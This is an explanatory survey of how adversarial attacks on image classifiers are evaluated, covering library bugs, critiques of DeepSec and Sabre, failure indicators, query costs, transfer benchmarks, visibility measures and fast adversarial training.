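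TorchAttacks' version of FAB under ℓ1 failed less visibly. On the undefended network, it made exactly as many passes on average as the original but succeeded on 5% of the images, compared with the original's 94%. On all five models, its success rate matched the share of images that the model already misclassified, so the attack apparently caused no new errors.

Cinà and colleagues say they found five programming errors, but they itemise only three:

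- The original code for BB crashes unless the model misclassifies every starting image.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during the projection step.

These are the less dangerous kind of error, because a user whose program crashes knows that something is wrong.

### DeepSec

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, wrote their own versions of 16 attacks and 13 defences to compare them on a common platform. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argues that both the code and the experimental design were wrong.

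DeepSec computed adversarial images on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them. This measures whether attacks transfer to a defence, but Ling and colleagues described it as a white-box test. Carlini compares the method to judging one cipher by an attack built to break another.

Some of the success rates were also implausibly low, even against the undefended models:

| Attack | Success in DeepSec | Success elsewhere |
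|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66%, with Carlini's code on DeepSec's model |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier work |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, with the official code in CleverHans |

The FGSM result is the strongest evidence of a fault, because the model was the same. The results for BIM and PGD are weaker evidence, since the earlier work may have used an easier model.

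DeepSec reported no error bars. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM has no random step, so the variation must come from something else in the set-up. If two attacks both vary this much, single runs of each have to differ by about 19 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas DeepSec's results for PGD and BIM differ by 6.8 points.

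Another fault in DeepSec reversed the ranking of two attacks. LLC takes one step towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many. DeepSec gave LLC a success rate of 39% against an adversarially trained model and ILLC 16.3%. But it tested each attack only on the images with which that attack had already fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the adversarially trained model with about 52 images and ILLC with 163.

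DeepSec averaged each defence's results over all the attacks. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the average does not measure an attacker's chance of success. The average also depends on how many weak attacks are in the set. Suppose a defence keeps 90% accuracy under a weak attack and 10% under a strong one, for an average of 50%. Adding three close copies of the weak attack raises the average to 74%, although neither the model nor the best attack has changed.

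The average also mixed norms. Carlini works out that a reported robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then a random attack for that norm. On CIFAR-10, the defence with the best average was one that other researchers had found weaker than the defence from Mądry's group.

Ling and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply. On their project website, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, they ask users to report bugs and contribute better code. According to Ecosyste.ms' page on *DEEPSEC*, the code was last changed on 21 May 2019, the same month as the critique.

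The ranking of defences in *DEEPSEC* would be wrong for a white-box attacker even if every attack had worked perfectly, but Carlini accepts that DeepSec's results may be informative about transfer. He examined four of the 16 attacks and one of the 13 defences and found a significant flaw in all five. He may have picked those whose results looked wrong, so the rest of the code could be better. The paper's abstract also reports that combining defences can improve the lower bound of their effectiveness, so the evaluation was not limited to averages.

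### One wrong line

IEEE S&P, the security conference that published DeepSec, accepted a defence called Sabre in 2024. Its designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the apparent improvement to a bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradients. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

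Sabre's designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. The new code contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below that of the baseline. Carlini (2024) says in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the figures in the Sabre paper already contained all the evidence that the evaluation was wrong. If so, reviewers could have caught the problem without running any code.

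### Six ways for an attack to fail

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to make such faults detectable by a program. They list six failures, with a test and a fix for each:

| Failure | Sign of it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or zero | The gradient has length zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component's gradient with a simple approximation (BPDA) |
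| The gradient is noisy | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes to the input |
| The attack discards its successes | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image found |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
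| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real one | Attack the whole defence, with a suitable loss |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with unlimited ε | Change the loss |

For example, suppose the best loss so far (here, lower is better for the attacker) falls from 10 to 2 over the whole run, including a fall of 0.2 in the last ten steps. Those steps account for 0.2/8, or 2.5%, of the total fall, so the attack needs more time.

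The researcher first checks for missing and noisy gradients on a few images, since either fault would make a full run pointless. The researcher runs the third, fourth and fifth tests after the attack, and the last if the attack still fails for no apparent reason. Pintor and colleagues admit that the fixes for the last two failures are hard to automate, because someone has to devise a better loss.

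Attack code surprisingly often discards successful adversarial examples it has already found. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. AutoAttack has a related problem: it returns the original image when it fails. This is harmless when the attack runs on the target model itself, but in a transfer test, a perturbed image that failed on the surrogate might still have fooled the target.

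They then re-tested seven defences on 100 images each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The fourth column shows the lower of the two figures from APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR.

| Defence | Main faults in the original test | Original | Better APGD | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | zero gradients | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | noisy gradients, discarded successes, too few steps | 67 | 28 | 9 |
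| Random input transformations | noisy gradients, discarded successes, too few steps | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble Diversity | too few steps | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | too few steps, tiny gradients | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | attack on the undefended network only | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | too few steps, attack stuck in the "reject" label | 75 | 2 | 3 |

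For k-WTA, the attack found and then discarded an adversarial example on 23% of the images. If that percentage is of all 100 images, returning those examples would alone have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 44%, with no extra computation.

Ignoring differences of one or two images, APGD did about as well as the repaired attacks on four of the seven defences, but it needed both losses to do so. Against distillation, cross-entropy left 99% of images correctly classified and DLR left none. Against Deep Neural Rejection, cross-entropy left 2%. DLR left 20% because this model tends to give all labels nearly the same score, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss almost zero. The fixes helped most on the other three defences, which have noisy gradients or a component with no usable gradient.

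The repaired test of k-WTA still left robust accuracy at 9%. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0.16% by using ten times as many random samples to smooth each gradient. Two of the indicators were still active after the repair, a correct sign that a better attack might exist.

It is less clear whether the indicators raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that the original tests were wrong. As a control, they ran PGD on one undefended and one adversarially trained network, and no indicator was triggered. But when they ran APGD on six other models published as robust, the unlimited-ε test failed on all six. They conclude that all these evaluations are unreliable.

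That conclusion is convincing for one of the six, where the unlimited attack failed on all ten test images and robust accuracy was 90%. On the other five, it failed on two to five images out of ten. An attack that fails when it can move any distance from the original image may still search well within 8/255 of it. Extra attacks barely lowered AutoAttack's figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks, so such a warning probably overstates the problem for those networks.

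### Checks a researcher can run

The indicators require access to each step of the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend simpler checks, most of which need only the final results. They call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass every item while some of the strongest defences fail a few.

A good first check is to raise ε until the attack breaks every image. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Accuracy above chance at that bound proves that the attack has failed. On MNIST, half the digits are less than 9 away in ℓ2 distance from an image with a different label, so a median robust distance above 9 is impossible.

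This check exposes broken code and severe gradient masking. It can't show whether an attack finds small changes, so it would have missed FAB's failure in AttackBench.

The success rate should also never fall as ε grows, because every change allowed at a small ε is still allowed at a larger one. DeepSec failed this check on MNIST, where attacks succeeded less often at ε = 0.6 than at 0.2. A fall may come from a bug in the code or from a step size that suits one ε but not another. Either way, the robust accuracy measured at the larger ε is too high, and the researcher can correct it by reusing the images found at the smaller ε.

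More steps should not weaken an attack, so if multi-step PGD does worse than single-step FGSM, something is wrong with the PGD attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they know of a case that needed a million.

Doubling the number of steps would have shown that the PGD runs used to test Ensemble Diversity were too short, but it would not have revealed the problem with defensive distillation, where the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress however long it runs. If the result stays the same with more steps, the attack may have found the best change it can, or it may never have moved, so the researcher should also plot the loss at each step.

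A white-box attack should beat a black-box attack, both on average and on nearly every image, because it has all the same information and more. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying an attack without gradients, a transfer attack from a similar undefended model, and at least 10,000 samples of random noise per image. If any of these fools the model on images that the white-box attack missed, the gradients are probably masked, and the researcher can study those images to find out why.

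The gradients may still be masked even if the white-box attack does better than the black-box one. Randomised models hinder most gradient-free attacks, and on both MeanSparse models Square Attack did not do well enough to trigger RobustBench's warning. The check can also take a lot of computation, because black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries per image. Pintor and colleagues claim that their indicators find the same faults without this computation.

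None of these checks shows whether the attack is faulty or the defence is unusual. To find out, Carlini and colleagues recommend running the attack on a model known to be weak, such as the same network with the defensive component removed. For a randomised defence, they suggest fixing the random choices first. An attack that also fails on the weak model needs repair. Running another library's version of the attack on the same images would also have caught most of the differences that AttackBench found. This comparison misses faults that both libraries share, and four libraries shared one in their versions of PGD.

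## Measurements of what success rate leaves out

An attack with sound code and a high success rate in a fair test can still be useless to a particular attacker. It may need more queries than a website allows, leave a pattern that a moderator would notice at once, or take too long to run. AttackBench recorded running time, and Sheatsley and colleagues included it in a score.

### Queries and their price

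For an attacker who can only query a model, every attempt takes time, incurs a fee or risks discovery. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) collected published results for 20 black-box attacks, most of which rely on queries, and worked out which results are comparable. They define the success rate over the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Mahmood and Rathbun's main example compares two query-based attacks on Inception v3. The reported success rates are 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, although their own results table gives ZO-ADMM 98%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Square Attack had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 5, while ZO-ADMM could make changes of any size.

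For each result, Mahmood and Rathbun record whether the label must be wrong, whether queries are limited and whether the size of the change is limited. They list no query limit for either of these results, so the only difference they record is the limit on the size of the change. A fair rerun would still have to fix both limits, because an attack with unlimited queries can keep trying until it succeeds.

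The next table gives more of their figures for untargeted attacks on Inception v3.

| Attack | Norm and bound | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | ℓ2, 5 | 92.2% | 1,100 |
| P-RGF | ℓ2, about 16.43 | 98.1% | 745 |
| Square Attack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 |
| ZO-NGD | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 97% | 582 |
| P-RGF | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 97.3% | 812 |
| PPBA | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 67.9% | 1,026 |

With the same ℓ∞ bound, Square Attack succeeds more often than P-RGF and needs about a quarter as many queries. The ℓ2 results seem to favor P-RGF on both success and queries, but its bound was more than three times as large as Square Attack's. Checking the three conditions would not have revealed this problem, because both results have a norm bound, so a reader also has to check the size of each bound.

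Most of these figures come from the attacks' own papers, which may have used different test images. The average number of queries can also mislead if it covers only successful attacks. Suppose one attack breaks 100 images, 90 of them with 100 queries each and ten with 2,000 each, for an average of 290. A second attack breaks the same 90 with 100 queries each but fails on the other ten. Its average is 100, so it looks more efficient even though it breaks fewer images and uses just as many queries on the ones it breaks.

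Counting queries also assumes that every query has the same consequences for the attacker. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that this is rarely true of security systems, which are built to detect bad content. A query that the system flags may trigger further checks, while one that it classifies as harmless has little effect on the attacker.

This can change which search method is best. Suppose an attacker wants a filter to accept a banned image and already has a heavily altered version that gets through. The label flips somewhere on the line between the two images. If the flip is equally likely to be in any of 100 equal intervals, repeatedly halving the range finds it in about seven queries, roughly half of them flagged. Moving one interval at a time from the altered version takes about 50 queries on average, but the filter flags only the last one. Halving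 is much better when all queries count equally, but stepping becomes better once a flagged query is roughly 20 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

Some "stealthy" attacks minimise flagged queries, but this is the right goal only if unflagged queries barely count against the attacker. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes a method for any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries, which adjusts both the search and the gradient estimates to lower the weighted total. On ImageNet, it reports a better trade-off than stealthy attacks, though this is another comparison by an attack's inventors.

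The number of queries an attack needs matters to anyone who attacks or protects a service that charges for queries, limits them or watches for suspicious ones. A researcher with a copy of the model can ignore it, apart from the computing time.

### Do newer transfer attacks beat older ones?

A transfer attacker doesn't have to query the target but is less likely to succeed. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, Mahmood and Rathbun report success rates of 74% for a transfer attack called Adaptive and 99.8% for RayS, which queries the target for labels.

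Researchers have proposed more than a hundred transfer attacks, but in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) judged only half of the earlier comparisons to be fair. They tested 23 attacks on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 bound.

Five of these attacks alter the image before computing each gradient, to try to make the result depend less on the surrogate's quirks. DI resizes and pads the image, TI shifts it, SI rescales its pixel values, VT adds noise and Admix blends in images from other classes. Averaging the gradients over several altered copies helps all five but takes more computation.

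With Inception v3 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the target and 20 copies for each attack, DI succeeded 76.46% of the time and VT 68.62%. With only one copy, DI's success rate fell to 65.38%, so comparing that result with VT's at 20 copies would make VT, the newer attack, look better. The next table shows success rates with five copies each and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 images that all the convolutional networks in the test classified correctly, but the vision transformer (ViT) misclassified about 5% of them before any attack.

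| Attack | Year | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 2019 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| TI | 2019 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
| SI | 2020 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| VT | 2021 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Admix | 2021 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

DI is the best of the five on every undefended target, and Admix, one of the two newest, is the worst. VT does slightly better than DI against the DiffPure defence (19.1% versus 16.1%), and on the commercial Google Cloud Vision service, SI and Admix are ahead of DI by one and two images out of 100, respectively. Zhao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that DI outperforms all its successors.

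They attribute DI's lead to how much its alteration changes the model's top logit. The average change is 0.23 for DI and −0.035 for Admix. This explanation fits the two extremes but not the attacks in between. TI transfers almost as well as DI, although its alteration changes the logit less than a hundredth as much. VT also transfers better than SI, despite changing the logit less.

In other groups of attacks, the newer ones did better. Among three attacks that use momentum, the success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 85.7% for MI-FGSM (2018) to 87.2% for NI (2020) and 92.1% for PI (2021).

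That progress may disappear when an attacker combines several techniques. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 30 methods in a benchmark called TA-Bench, with ε = 8/255. It measured the target models' accuracy on 5,000 attacked images, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The best simple combination added noise to the image, dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used PI's momentum. It left an average accuracy of 42.42%. Replacing PI with NI gave 42.45%, and replacing it with MI-FGSM gave 42.46%.

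Li and colleagues then added more complicated methods to this combination. NAA, published in 2022, changes the loss to disrupt the features that matter most inside the network. It cut average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7% when added to BIM, the best result of any method they could test on all ten surrogates. But it didn't help when added to the stronger combination, where accuracy rose slightly from 42.4% to 42.6%.

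The reversal is clearer for methods that retrain the surrogate. The next table gives the average accuracy of nine target models under each attack, with ResNet-50 as the initial surrogate.

| Method | Year | Added to BIM | Added to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| RFA | 2021 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| DRA | 2022 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| LGV | 2022 | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| MoreBayesian | 2023 | 63.4 | 27.1 |

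A researcher who tested these methods with BIM would choose RFA, but RFA makes the stronger attack worse. MoreBayesian, the newest method, does best with the combination and improves on it by almost nine points. Li and colleagues invented MoreBayesian, so an independent test would be useful, but they also tuned the competing methods on separate images.

Some methods owed their success to extra computation. VT, for example, computes 20 gradients per step. Li and colleagues compared VT and two similar methods, IR and TAIG, with simple baselines that altered the image in the same way and computed as many gradients. The baselines did better in all three comparisons.

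*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger benchmark, ran each untargeted attack for ten steps and measured how often it fooled 13 models, including the ResNet-50 surrogate. MI-FGSM averaged 38.3%. Several later attacks did no better, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and VA-I-FGSM at 32.3%, while GRA reached 67.9%. VT combined with MI-FGSM reached 52.7%, but the benchmark gave every attack the same number of steps, not the same number of gradient computations, so the 14-point gain over MI-FGSM is not good evidence for VT's central idea.

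The number of steps can favour one kind of attack. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peak within about ten steps and may then get worse, while most other iterative attacks need about 50 to converge. Wang and colleagues stopped untargeted attacks after ten steps, and Li and colleagues ran theirs for 100. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which would show whether a benchmark stopped an attack too early or too late.

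Newer methods sometimes do better under equal settings, but the year of publication is a poor guide to performance. Wang and colleagues confirm that BIM transfers less well than FGSM, even though it is much stronger on the surrogate. On the other 12 models, BIM's success rate averaged about 22% and FGSM's about 29%.

### The choice of surrogate

Changing the surrogate can matter more than changing the attack. Li and colleagues ran their combination with each of ten models as the surrogate. The other nine models had an average accuracy of 32.7% when the surrogate was the vision transformer ViT-B, and 58.6% when it was Inception v3. Inception v3 was the worst surrogate of the ten, and the MI-FGSM results described earlier also used it. Each average leaves out a different model, so they are not perfectly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points.

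Vision transformers were generally good surrogates, but not for every target. The next table shows the targets' accuracy under SGM, an attack that makes more use of the gradients that flow through a network's skip connections.

| Surrogate | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B | Average over nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 28.5 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 32.0 |
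| ViT-B | 28.3 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 28.8 | 23.3 | 28.8 |

An attacker who knows that the target is an older convolutional network such as VGG-19 should choose ResNet-50. One who knows nothing about the target may prefer ViT-B, which has the better average and the better worst case. Researchers who test only on older convolutional networks, as many have, will miss this difference.

The surrogate's training matters too. An attack called SE left the targets with 35.9% accuracy when the surrogate was ViT-B, 18.6% when it was DeiT-B and 24.7% when it was BEiT-B, although all three share an architecture.

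The best attack also depends on which defence, if any, protects the target. Zhao and colleagues tested NRP and DiffPure, two defences that try to clean an image before classifying it. CDA, which trains a network to generate perturbations, succeeded 3.9% of the time against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure, while PI succeeded 93.3% of the time against NRP and 20.4% against DiffPure. They attribute this reversal to the noise each defence uses. NRP was trained on smooth, large-scale patterns like CDA's, while DiffPure relies on fine-grained random noise and is better at removing fine-grained perturbations.

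Transfer matters to an attacker who has no access to the target, and to the owner of a model that outsiders cannot inspect. The owner should test with several surrogates and several kinds of attack, because a real attacker may choose any of them. Attacks can also transfer to commercial services. GAPF, another attack that trains a generator, changed Google Cloud Vision's top label on 94 of 100 images, compared with 55 for PGD. These figures may overstate the harm, because any new label counted as a success, even if it also described the picture.

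### Visibility within the same bound

A transfer attack can become stronger while staying within ε by making its changes easier to see, for instance by changing more of the values by the full ε.

Zhao and colleagues measured how visible the changes were with several standard scores. PSNR depends on the average squared change. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Higher PSNR and SSIM mean a less visible change, as does lower LPIPS. All the attacks in the table had the same bound of 16/255 and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rates are for DenseNet-121.

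| Attack | Success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| DI | 99.0% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| RFA | 77.7% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 |
| CDA | 99.2% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 |
| BIA | 97.1% | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical (root-mean-square) change is

typical change = 10^(−PSNR/20)

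This gives 0.039 for PGD, or about 10 of the 255 colour steps, and 0.062 for CDA, or almost 16 steps. CDA therefore changes nearly every value by nearly the full amount allowed. Its average squared change is about two and a half times PGD's, though both use the same ε.

Almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transfer. The conflict may not be inevitable, because DI transferred far better than PGD with almost identical scores on these three measures. MI-FGSM was weaker and more visible than DI. However, DI did worse than PGD and MI-FGSM on a fourth measure, FID, which compares whole sets of images. RFA's rank also depends on the measure, since it had the best SSIM in the table but the second-worst PSNR.

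Because the scores disagree, human judgments are helpful. Zhao and colleagues had ten graduate students judge 3,000 pairs of adversarial images, choosing the one with the higher visual quality or calling them similar. The students rated the attacks that use generators, such as CDA and BIA, as the worst. This supports the general pattern, but the pairs came from only ten original photographs, and the students knew about adversarial examples. Comparing two altered images side by side also differs from noticing that a single image looks wrong.

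A change can also be easy for software to detect. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. CDA would be easy to spot even from the target's labels, because the target labeled almost all of its images "harp".

These comparisons fix ε and let both success and visibility vary. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) instead made the attacks equally successful before comparing the changes they made to the images. For each model, dataset and norm, it used the ε that reduced accuracy to a third of its normal value, for example from 90% to 30%.

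They varied the p in the ℓp norm from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and tested nine network architectures on four sets of images. Because the study compares norms rather than different algorithms under one norm, it doesn't show whether DI or MI-FGSM makes less visible changes, although one could find out by equalising success in the same way.

Duhme and colleagues measured how sparse and how smooth the changes were. For sparsity, they used two alternatives to the ℓ0 norm because it counts changes too small to see. One of these, the Hoyer measure, is 0 if all values change equally and 1 if only one changes. For a picture with four values, the changes (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an ℓ0 size of 4, but the first has a Hoyer score of 0.97 and the second has a score of 0. To measure smoothness, they blurred the pattern of changes and checked how much it altered, since blurring hardly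 affects a smooth pattern.

A change to a few isolated pixels is sparse but not smooth, so the two goals can conflict. The best compromise was usually a p between 1.3 and 1.5, though it varied with the model and dataset. It also depends on how much weight each goal gets, and both are only proxies for what people notice.

A defender estimating the worst case within ε can ignore visibility, because every change inside the bound counts equally, but someone modelling a real attacker may need to consider it. If human moderators check the images, CDA's high success rate may be less useful than DI's. If only a program checks them, visibility hardly matters, although the program's owner could still look for a sudden run of images classified as harps.

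### Attacks inside a training loop

The people who train robust models use attacks for a different purpose. In adversarial training, each step computes adversarial examples and then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on them:

minimise over the model's parameters: average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation in adversarial training is a fixed-bound attack, and it has to run again on every batch because the model keeps changing. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Adding FGSM raises this to two of each, and adding ten-step PGD raises it to 11. A strong attack that takes 1,000 passes per image may be practical for a single test, but it would make training roughly a thousand times slower.

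The obvious way to reduce computation is to train with FGSM, but this can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Meanwhile, its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and can even exceed its accuracy on unmodified images.

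Teymourian and colleagues trace the failure to the fixed size of the FGSM step. They trained a model on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255 until it failed, then tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller step of 2/255. The model had learned to classify the points where the training attack landed, but it still misclassified some points closer to the original image. PGD takes smaller steps, so it finds the errors that FGSM skips.

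One remedy is to vary the attack, for instance by starting from a random point, as PGD does. SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, does this and also adapts the step size to the shape of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p the signs of its entries and g′ the gradient after the step. SORA keeps a running average of the ratio

v = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

and uses it to set the largest step for the next batch:

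α* = α₀ / (1 − v), up to a fixed maximum

The numerator of v is the slope of the loss along the step direction after the step, and the denominator is the slope before it. If the loss is linear, the slope stays the same, v is 1 and the step can be as long as the maximum allows. If a step of size α₀ halves the slope, v is 0.5. If the slope keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero at 2α₀, where the loss peaks, and the formula gives this value. SORA then draws a random step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value, so the model can't learn to defend against only one distance.

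The gradients can also give an early warning that the model is about to fail. Teymourian and colleagues measure the angle between g and g′, which adds almost no computation because training already needs nearly all of this information. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. This leaves time to change the step size before the model fails, which is useful because recovering afterwards takes a lot of computation.

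Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA, using the same settings on every dataset, matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier fast methods. Here too, the method's inventors ran the comparison, but they gave each earlier method the single best configuration from previous work.

The finished model's robustness to a separate, stronger attack and the training time are what matter to someone training a model. The training attack's own success rate can be badly misleading. For example, FGSM's success rate is lowest just after the training has failed.
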